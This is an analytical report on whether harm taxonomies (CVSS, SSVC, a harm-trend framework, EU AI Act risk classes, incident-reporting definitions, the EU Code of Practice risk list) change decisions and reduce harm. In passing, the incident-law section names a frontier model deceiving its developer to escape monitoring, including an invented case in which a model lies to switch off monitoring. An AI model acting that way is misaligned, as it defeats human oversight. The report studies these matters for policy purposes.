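CVSS has clearly changed decisions. The payment-card industry's security standard, for example, requires merchants to fix flaws that score 4 or more on internet-facing systems before they can pass a scan. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) asked whether fixing flaws by score reduces the risk of attack. They borrowed the case-control method that epidemiologists used to link smoking with lung cancer. The "cases" were flaws that criminals were known to have exploited, and the "controls" were otherwise similar flaws with no recorded attacks. If a high score were a good warning sign, it would be much more common among the cases.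 The measure of risk reduction was

P(exploited | flagged) − P(exploited | not flagged)

where "flagged" means that a policy would have told the organisation to fix the flaw.

Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS severity score was no better than picking flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a significantly better reason to fix a flaw, and the best reason was that criminals were already selling tools to exploit it. Companies that patched by severity had changed their decisions at considerable expense, but they were hardly any safer from attack than if they had fixed the same number of flaws at random.

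This is the clearest example in any field close to AI of a taxonomy that changed decisions without improving them. CVSS can still help a team choose between two flaws that criminals already exploit, because the score mainly describes how bad an attack would be. Allodi and Massacci measured whether attacks occurred. The mistake was to treat a category of severity as a category of risk. People risk making the same mistake if they decide which AI systems to inspect using a taxonomy that sorts incidents by type of harm.

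### Categories based on what attackers do

In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a much simpler classification, a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It lists flaws that attackers have already used and that have a fix or workaround. Federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date, while other organisations may use the list as they like.

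Organisations fix the listed flaws faster. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security problems, reported in 2024 that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Not all of this difference is due to the list. Flaws under active attack also attract press coverage and urgent warnings from the software's maker, so many organisations would have hurried anyway. A better estimate would compare how fast organisations fixed the same flaw before and after CISA listed it, allowing for news of the attacks. That would still measure only speed, but speed is a reasonable stand-in for safety here because criminals are known to be using these flaws.

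The list's weakness is that somebody has to be attacked before a flaw is added. That is tolerable for software flaws, most of which harm few victims before a warning goes out. An equivalent list for AI could work for voice-cloning scams, but not for a harm whose first occurrence would be a catastrophe.

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces severity scores with categories that are themselves decisions. In CISA's version, the analyst works through a short decision tree, judging whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, how much control it would give the attacker, and how much the organisation's mission and public wellbeing depend on the affected system. Each path ends in one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means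 doing so while watching it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

The same flaw can be rated "Act" for a hospital and "Track" for a bakery. With CVSS, both could see the same score of 9.8 and have to decide for themselves what to do.

This design has a good theoretical argument behind it. Merging categories that call for the same action doesn't reduce decision value, so an organisation with four possible responses never needs more than four categories for that decision. But the argument depends on the tree assigning the right action to each case. A tree could be just as easy to follow and still direct most of the effort to the wrong flaws. A label that names an action therefore still needs the kind of test that Allodi and Massacci applied to severity scores.

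### An AI framework with responses built in

Mengesha and colleagues recently proposed a counterpart for AI, a monitoring framework that classifies whole types of harm by how they are changing. The analyst estimates the harm, H, and the exposure, E (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur), in each of two periods. The category depends on whether exposure is growing and whether harm per exposure, H/E, is growing.

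| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Implied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, more monitoring, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed and find out why harm is intensifying |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Possibly nothing further |

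If the evidence is too poor to determine either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable". An incident count can rise because a system has become more dangerous or because more people use it, and this classification separates the two explanations.

Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Incident databases held too few cases to estimate the total, so the researchers combined other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all major chatbots, which they estimated had grown from 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's tests to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

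| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm (E) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (H) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure (H/E) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the category is "mitigating". To allow for uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within roughly those limits and classified each draw. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

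These weights include an adjustment, so they are not ordinary probabilities. With the same inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and is nearly flat in the rest. The researchers subtract the share of draws in which the rate rises from the share in which it falls (0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68) and count only that much of the total as classifiable. (They do the same for exposure, but it rises in almost every draw, so this changes nothing.) Most of the 31.6% therefore comes from a deliberately cautious rule, and reading 58.6% as the chance that chatbots had become safer per conversation would understate what the model implies.

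The simulation also treats errors in the harm and exposure figures as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad responses. If they had overestimated the number of users tenfold, both figures would be ten times too high and harm per exposure would be unchanged. Its downward trend therefore depends almost entirely on the rates of bad responses, which come from one company's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. The researchers applied those rates to every other chatbot, including companion apps designed to agree with their users. An independent test of several companies' chatbots would do more to settle the category than better data on how many people use them.

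### When the category points the wrong way

A correct category may still imply the wrong response. "Mitigating" calls for continued monitoring, which sounds less urgent than "escalating", yet the estimated number of bad conversations grew by 1.6 million. If a new safeguard could prevent 10% of them at a fixed cost, it would have prevented 240,000 in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The case for it therefore became stronger in the same year that the category became more reassuring. The choice should depend on how much harm the safeguard would prevent, and the direction of a trend is a poor guide to that.

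Mengesha and colleagues warn that a harm classed as "mitigating" can be large and growing, and that the category should always appear beside the underlying estimates. Busy readers may not look at those estimates. Organisations turned CVSS scores into a patching rule, which suggests that many readers will rely on the category alone.

In the other worked examples, the evidence seldom supports any category. The best-supported case is crashes involving self-driving cars, because companies must report them. These crashes were classed as mitigating, with a weight of 91%. American regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

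AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, investment scams using deepfakes, and wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams were all unclassifiable. For the arrests, there is no reliable figure for exposure because nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police search with facial recognition. A legislator could respond to that gap by requiring police forces to disclose their searches, so "unclassifiable" may be more useful to them than a confident label based on guesswork.

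### What 42 practitioners said they wanted

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They came from banks, consultancies, universities, governments and campaign groups. Many followed AI incidents through news alerts and personal contacts, and wanted a better way to do it. Financial firms hoped to use trends to justify security reviews, and campaigners wanted evidence that would persuade decision-makers.

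The researchers also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. After learning that each question takes one to two hours to analyse, 35 said they would have time to apply the method themselves. All but two said they would use a dashboard of results if they could trust it.

These are stated intentions, and nobody in the study used a classification to choose a safeguard. People who agree to discuss incident monitoring are also probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. Some of those consulted doubted that the method would be practical for them, because they worked on AI systems before release or because policies already determined what they did. A new category would not change what the second group did unless somebody rewrote those policies.

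When asked how hard it is to know which AI harms are increasing, 23 of the 44 survey respondents chose one of the two "easy" answers and 13 chose one of the two "hard" ones, yet 40 said that better methods for tracking change were needed. Some may have misread the scale, or they may think it is obvious which harms are increasing but want to know by how much. It would be worth finding out, because a classification that confirms what its users already believe can do much less to change their decisions.

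For a stronger test, researchers could follow a few of these organisations for a year. Before seeing each classification, the people responsible would write down what they planned to do and what they would do for each possible category. The researchers could then check whether any plan changed, and whether the change made sense given the absolute amount of harm.

### The price of building the response into the category

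Categories defined by action avoid the most common failure of harm taxonomies, which is that nobody knows what to do with the label. But they suit only the actions available when the taxonomy is designed. Suppose a platform's only response to both fraud and harassment is to suspend the offender's account, which averts 6 units of harm per case. It files both under "suspend", which makes no difference to the harm averted. A year later, banks offer a service that averts 10 units in a fraud case and none in a harassment case. If half the cases are fraud, a platform that had kept the two labels could now avert an average of 8 units per case by sending only the fraud cases to the banks. A platform that recorded only "suspend" can't tell which cases those are. Sending them all would avert an average of 5, so it does better to keep suspending every account and avert 6.

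Descriptive categories last longer because the facts of a case don't change when a new safeguard appears. One compromise is to record the facts and use a rule that anyone can revise to decide the action. SSVC can work this way if organisations save their answers to its questions as well as the final label. For AI incidents, an annotator could record the harm, the likely cause and the people affected, and each regulator or company could apply its own decision tree to the same record. This takes more work, because annotators must collect facts that no current decision requires.

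Gaming is harder to prevent. When a label determines who has to spend money, those people have a reason to influence it. In the Mengesha framework, a company could make its product look safer by broadening what counts as exposure. If it persuaded the analyst to include 12 million ordinary conversations about low mood in the 2025 figure but not the 2024 one, exposure would double and harm per exposure would fall from 33% to 17%, with no fewer bad responses. Using the same definition for both years would prevent this, but the company may still be the only source of the data.

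Purely descriptive categories can be gamed too, because of partition dependence, the tendency to allocate more to a subject when it is split into more categories. A department that wants a larger share of a safety budget can propose splitting its subject into more subcategories, each of which may look like a sensible refinement. Whoever sets the budget could require evidence that a proposed subcategory needs a different response from related ones, and fix the department's total before anyone divides it further.

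## Categories that trigger legal duties

Most people who use a harm taxonomy can ignore a label they disagree with, unless a law attaches a duty to that category. Law is therefore the clearest case of a category changing what people must do.

Borderline decisions also have large consequences because the duties start all at once. If a system falls just inside the "high-risk" class of the EU's AI Act, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must meet all the requirements of that class. A study for the European Commission estimated the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a company with 50 employees. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which cites that estimate, found that German AI start-ups had raised a median of €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on their risk class. One borderline decision could therefore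 cost a typical start-up between 9% and 22% of all the money it had raised. If a high-risk system is wrongly left out of the class, job applicants or patients lack the legal protections intended for them.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four classes of AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep detailed technical documentation. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, must ensure people know they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no mandatory requirements for the rest.

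The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to a system that is a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys or medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The second depends on what the system is used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

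A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the example of software that organises CV information so that recruiters can search it. Software that helps a recruiter decide whom to hire can be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

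In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which would have started to apply that August. These are the dates under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
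| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A category can determine whether a product is legal to sell. Under the newest EU ban, companies may no longer sell apps like the one that students in Spain used to make fake nude images of their schoolmates.

The high-risk duties will not apply to every high-risk system. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a single unit was sold before the relevant date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. An AI safety component in an industrial machine can still be high-risk, but the July amendments moved most of its maker's duties to the EU's machinery law. A count of high-risk systems will therefore overstate the number of providers subject to the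 Act's full duties.

Providers also don't yet know exactly what compliance will involve. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets official technical standards, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems.

### How often the rule gives a clear answer

appliedAI's *AI Act* (March 2023) applied the draft rules to a sample of AI systems. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety, where a wrong classification could do a lot of damage.

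The appliedAI Institute for Europe later used the final text to classify 628 German start-ups. A language model collected 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions, and five models voted on the class of each use. Two people then checked the labels, and each start-up received the class of its riskiest use.

| Class | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
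| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Not conclusively classified | 69 | – |

The Commission predicted in 2021 that 5–15% of AI *applications* would be high-risk. The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above that range, but it counted *companies* by their riskiest application. The start-ups had about 3.9 uses each. If every high-risk start-up had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The results by company don't show which is closer to the truth. The reviewers also ignored the exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk, so some of the 142 start-ups may have no high-risk system.

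The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in the first study to 11% in the second (69 of 628), but this doesn't show that the law became clearer. The samples were different, and counting by company misses some unclear uses. A start-up with one clearly high-risk use counted as high-risk even if nobody could classify its other uses.

Some of the remaining doubt came from missing facts. For example, the reviewers could not tell whether one company's motion-tracking software could identify individuals, but the company would know. Other cases would be unclear even to a provider with full information. Software that predicts when a factory machine will need repair may be low-risk, while the same software in a wind turbine may be high-risk because turbines are part of critical infrastructure. A tool that plans work shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but could become high-risk if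 it also uses employees' characteristics.

The study also tests machine classification. The models' votes put 197 start-ups in the high-risk class, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower one. If the reviewers were right, more than a quarter of the start-ups that the models labelled high-risk would have paid for compliance they didn't need had they trusted the label. The reviewers moved no start-ups up into the high-risk class. That may mean the models missed no high-risk systems, but the reviewers started from the models' labels and could have overlooked the same systems. The institute didn't use stronger checks because it wanted a rough map of the industry, not a legal ruling.

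### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Under the Act, the first person to classify a system usually works for its provider and may not be a lawyer. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) turned the rules into a series of questions on a website and tested the site with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI systems while researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone after a short tutorial, and the website recorded which kinds of help they opened.

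Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether another EU law covered their product and required an independent assessment. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of any of 20 separate laws. Ten of the people the researchers had watched answered a follow-up survey, and only half of them felt confident using the tool without help.

The study gives no accuracy rate. The researchers saw "several cases" in which people misread the rules and chose the wrong class, but they do not report how many of the 78 results a lawyer would have accepted. The number of people who reported difficulty is a poor substitute, because people can misread a term without noticing. For example, an engineer who knows machinery law may apply its definition of "safety component", which is different. Researchers could measure accuracy by having lawyers classify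 the same systems without seeing the employees' answers. They could then report the results for borderline and easy systems separately.

EU lawmakers have since accepted that the definition of "safety component" was not clear enough and rewritten it. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

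The new wording resolves only part of the problem. For example, the German reviewers could not classify a product that analyses lithium-ion batteries to improve their safety, performance and lifespan. Its safety purpose now suggests that it is a "safety component", whereas a version that only extended battery life would probably be excluded if its failure endangered nobody. But the provider still has to work out which products the batteries go into and whether those products need an independent assessment.

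The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may help more, because they contain over 130 pages of examples. For instance, grading software is high-risk when used on university students, but not in a language-learning app whose course leads to no qualification. A system that predicts whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but one that predicts where crime will happen is not. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people opened definitions and examples more often than other kinds of help, so the format is promising. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading the guidelines helps people classify systems more accurately.

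### The incentive to classify low

A provider saves money by choosing a lower risk class for its system. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose measurements or methods that make a system look less dangerous than it is. If other providers had the same incentive, they could all understate the risk and still agree with each other, which would produce a high kappa.

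A simple calculation shows when the incentive wins. Suppose that compliance costs C, that the system has a probability p of really being high-risk, that the authorities discover a share q of wrongly classified systems, and that discovery costs the provider F in fines and repairs. A provider who cares only about money will accept the high-risk label if

p · q · F > C

With C = €250,000, F = €2 million and q = 25%, the provider complies only if p is above 50%. If the authorities discover fewer than one case in eight, complying never saves the provider money, even for a system that is obviously high-risk. Many companies obey the law for other reasons, and some customers will insist on compliance. But weak enforcement would make the high-risk class look smaller than it is, and most of the missing systems would be ones whose providers had a plausible excuse.

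The Act has some protection against this. Providers who use an exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Under the draft guidelines, a provider of a general-purpose system also cannot use a broad disclaimer to avoid the high-risk class.

### Incidents that someone must report

Legal categories apply to events as well as systems. Sidhu and colleagues consider inconsistent definitions of an incident a bigger problem than competing taxonomies, because the definition determines people's obligations. They compare the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act with the "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI models).

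| | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; some deception by a model |
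| Does harm have to occur? | Yes | Yes, except for deception |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it.)

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the New York law tied its reporting duty to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage. Legislators dropped that threshold, which made some events reportable even if nobody is hurt.

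California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition treats near misses inconsistently. Deception can count before anyone is hurt, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, even though the theft might be more dangerous.

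The table shows how differently the definitions apply to three incidents from earlier in this report and one invented case. Each event is treated as if it happened where the law in question was fully in force.

| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest Robert Williams after a false facial-recognition match | Probably reportable within 15 days, if the arrest breached an EU law that protects fundamental rights | No: the software is not a frontier model |
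| A fourteen-year-old boy kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot | Probably not as a high-risk system, although a death counts as serious | Probably not |
| Armed police handcuff a student after a weapons detector mistakes a bag of chips for a gun | Probably not | No: the detector is not a frontier model |
| *Invented:* a frontier model lies to its developer to switch off monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if it happened outside such a test and materially increased catastrophic risk |

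The chatbot case is the most troubling. The death fits the EU's definition of a serious incident, but the reporting duty applies to providers of *high-risk* systems, and a companion chatbot is not obviously on either list of those systems. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, with details in a voluntary code of practice, so the developer of the underlying model might have to report. In California, a single death is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, and a conversation that goes badly is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

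The weapons detector fails for a different reason. It probably isn't part of a product that needs an independent assessment under one of the listed laws, and its use probably doesn't appear in Annex III. It would have to meet one of these conditions to qualify, even if its purpose of protecting people makes it a safety component.

Whether the Williams case meets the definition is a legal judgment. Thirty hours in a cell is a serious harm, but the definition covers it only if somebody breached a law that protects fundamental rights, and a supplier's engineers may not be able to determine that within fifteen days. The supplier would also have to find out about the arrest, probably from the police.

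Of the three real events, the EU's high-risk rules would probably require a report of the arrest but not of the death. A regulator trying to find out which AI systems harm children would therefore need a source besides mandatory reports, such as the public incident databases. The definitions may still suit their own purposes. California's legislators wanted early warning of catastrophes, and a duty to report every harmful conversation could make those warnings harder to notice.

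### New duties, new conduct and less harm

A legal category can change a company's duties without changing its conduct or reducing harm. From 2 December 2027, for example, a company whose software ranks job applicants will legally have to manage the software's risks. It may test for bias and correct what it finds, or it may only document what it already does.

There is good evidence that the high-risk class creates a new duty, but none yet of the other two effects, because the duty does not apply yet. The German study can't show how investors responded to the law, because its funding data date from July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force. In those data, it found no sign that investors were treating high-risk start-ups differently.

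Companies may change their conduct before the deadline, though not always in a useful way. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers draft their promotional materials carefully and avoid language that promotes high-risk uses, unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. A provider could respond by preventing customers from using its software to judge job applicants, which would protect them. It could also reword its brochure and keep selling the same software to recruiters, leaving applicants no safer. Telling these responses apart requires data on how customers use the product.

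The date the duties take effect, 2 December 2027, will provide another test. Systems that reach the market earlier mostly escape the duties, so a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to launch before then. A surge of launches just before the date, followed by a lull, would be strong evidence that the category had changed companies' conduct, but in a way that postponed protection. Researchers could also compare the safeguards in systems launched shortly before and shortly after the date, though they would have to allow for the likelihood that companies that rush to beat a deadline are less careful anyway.

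Regulators could estimate how often providers misuse the exemptions by reclassifying a random sample of registered systems. If 30 of 200 turned out to be high-risk, the error rate would be about 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. This sample would miss providers who never registered, so regulators would also need to sample products on sale.

Measuring harm is harder, because a reporting duty changes how many incidents are reported. Suppose a type of system causes 1,000 serious incidents a year, of which 5% become known. A new law halves the number of incidents and raises the share that become known to 50%. Recorded incidents rise from 50 to 250 a year, so the law appears to have increased harm fivefold, although it prevents 500 incidents a year. A drop in reports could be just as misleading if companies had learned to describe incidents in ways that fall outside the definition.

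A fair test therefore needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the law's categories, and a measure of how much people use the systems. For recruitment software, researchers could send matched fictional applications before and after the deadline and compare how often the software rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups. For facial recognition, they could use court records to count arrests that followed a false match and, if police forces had to disclose how many searches they ran, divide by that number.

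## Tracing a taxonomy's influence on policy and company safeguards

Most harm taxonomies have no legal force, so they can affect decisions only through the people who read them. This influence is hard to establish because a decision can match a taxonomy for several reasons. Suppose a bank starts checking callers for cloned voices, and its policy cites a taxonomy that lists voice fraud. The taxonomy may have given the bank the idea. Or the bank may have acted because it lost money to a scammer, and used the taxonomy only to categorize the decision. Or someone may have added the citation a year later to satisfy an auditor.

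Political scientists separate such explanations by process tracing, reconstructing step by step how a decision was made. The investigator needs dated drafts, which show whether the category appeared before or after the decision, and a record of the reasons people gave at the time. People sometimes give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so the investigator also needs to test a rival explanation, such as the scam. Comparing similar banks can help with this. If another bank lost money to the same scammer and introduced the same check without ever seeing the taxonomy, the taxonomy probably made little difference.

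Some kinds of evidence are much more informative than others. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | the taxonomy mattered) / P(evidence | it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the taxonomy influenced the banks. If banks cite it 90% of the time when it influenced them and 60% of the time when it didn't, finding a citation raises the probability only to 27%. An early draft that copies the taxonomy's unusual wording and gives the taxonomy as the reason for the check might turn up 30% of the time when it influenced them, but only 1% of the time when it didn't. Finding such a draft would raise the probability from 20% to 88%.

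### Reported uses of the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes figures and examples of how people use its AI Risk Repository. Most of them are evidence only of adoption, not of later effects such as better outcomes.

| Evidence | Highest effect it supports | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Over 370,000 website users | None, only that people saw the site | What visitors did next |
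| Over 360 citations, including two International AI Safety Reports | Adoption | A recommendation that changed because of the repository |
| Credo AI's controls framework | Adoption, and perhaps a changed decision about a product's structure | A control that Credo AI would otherwise have left out |
| Partnership on AI's mapping of incidents to the categories | Adoption | A policy proposal that the mapping changed |
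| Praise from users | Adoption, for those who describe their use | A dated example of a choice they made differently |

Even the citation count may overstate use. At the rate Schoormann and colleagues found for information-systems taxonomies, only about 160 of the 360 citations would involve any use of the repository or its subject. Some commentary also recommends the repository without describing a decision that used it. For example, *Naming the unseen*, by Previtali and Furtado, presents it to governance professionals as a way to organize competing frameworks.

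Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, is the most promising case. Its Harmonized Controls Framework connects more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. According to its head of AI, the company started its risk taxonomy from the repository and drew on MIT's separate taxonomy of mitigations to organise the controls. The head of AI is in a position to know, but Credo AI's staff could have read many of the 74 documents behind the repository themselves and might have ended up with the same controls. The company could show that the repository made a difference by publishing its list of controls from before and after using it. Even then, the repository would have changed a safeguard only if a customer switched on one of the added controls.

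Companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a safeguard, so the repository may well have changed decisions without leaving a public trace. More than 500 people or organisations have expressed interest in collaborating with the initiative. It could ask a random sample of them to name one decision that the repository changed and to share documents from before and after.

### Four versions of the EU's list

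A taxonomy's influence is easier to trace in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because its drafts were published. The voluntary Code gives companies that make the most capable general-purpose models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks". Independent experts led the drafting and had to decide which risks counted as systemic.

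The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated December 2024, listed five, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed four. The final version, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the same four.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
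|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
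| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional | Depends on the company's own analysis |

A category can also stay on the list while its scope changes. In November 2024, the manipulation category included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. By March 2025, it covered only the targeted distortion of people's behaviour. The final text added the distortion of their beliefs.

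Later summaries can be wrong, so they are a poor substitute for the drafts. In the second draft of the Code, assessing large-scale discrimination was still compulsory, and the final Code treats its four listed risks differently from all others. Yet Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that critics attacked the second draft for making large-scale discrimination optional, and that the final Code doesn't distinguish between systemic risks.

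A company that signs the Code must assess each of the four risks, regardless of its own view of them. It must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It can't go ahead with the model unless it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error.

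For discrimination, the company first decides whether the risk is systemic. One condition is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company that concludes the risk isn't systemic can stop there. Otherwise, nearly all the same duties follow, although the company may use a standard other than capability tiers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns that this leaves it uncertain whether companies will consider discrimination in practice.

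### Where the list came from

Published lists of risks played a documented part in the drafting of the Code. According to the second draft, the drafters considered, among other things, whether major international frameworks recognised a risk. The draft's examples included a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, reports from the UN and the OECD, and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, but not the MIT repository. The repository cannot have influenced the Code through the interim safety report, which came out in May 2024, three months before the repository was released.

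Yoshua Bengio, whose praise for the repository appears on MIT's website, chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the repository could have influenced the drafts through him. But a different group handled risk assessment, and Bengio had also led the interim safety report, which the draft does name.

International lists of risks still can't explain which risks are on the draft code's compulsory list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the 2025 International AI Safety Report recognises privacy and environmental risks as systemic, but neither is on the compulsory list.

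Company practice fits the final list better. Another consideration in the second draft was whether AI companies or researchers had already shown that they could assess part of the risk. In December 2023, OpenAI had published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risk that tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. These correspond closely to the Code's final four. The drafters may have chosen risks that companies already tested for, or they and OpenAI may have drawn on the same research, and the dates alone don't show which.

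The research group METR later based a template for company policies mainly on the Code's third draft, so METR's *Safety and Security Framework* has the same four risks. If several companies fill in the template, their agreement will be evidence of the Code's influence, but not independent evidence that these are the right four.

### Why discrimination left the list

In March 2025, the drafters explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced models. They said other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, and named the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data-protection law and its laws on digital services and markets.

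In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act told the Commission's vice-president for technology that the code's drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the makers of those models must assess. They argued that capability partly determines whether a model is covered, but that the maker of a covered model must also assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

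The drafters can fairly defend their choice by citing the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The letter omits that phrase when it quotes the definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* attributes this restriction to the Act itself and calls it a conceptual error. CDT argues that discrimination can still meet the condition, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

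But the legal argument doesn't explain the timing, because the definition was the same in December 2024, when discrimination was on the list. Brando Benifei, one of the letter's signatories, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker draft. Torchio and Goodgeri cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to the Commission. They also mention pressure from the US administration, but the news report they cite appeared in late April, after discrimination had moved. Not everyone wanted a longer list. In its *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI platform Hugging Face complained that the third draft kept two of the "most problematic" categories.

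The change could reflect a closer reading of the law, lobbying or both. The best evidence would be the 336 responses to the survey on the second draft. If companies asked the drafters to remove discrimination and the third draft adopted their reasoning, lobbying would be a more likely explanation. The drafters gave a more specific reason for a smaller change. They went back to the name "loss of control" because respondents had found it clearer than "loss of human oversight".

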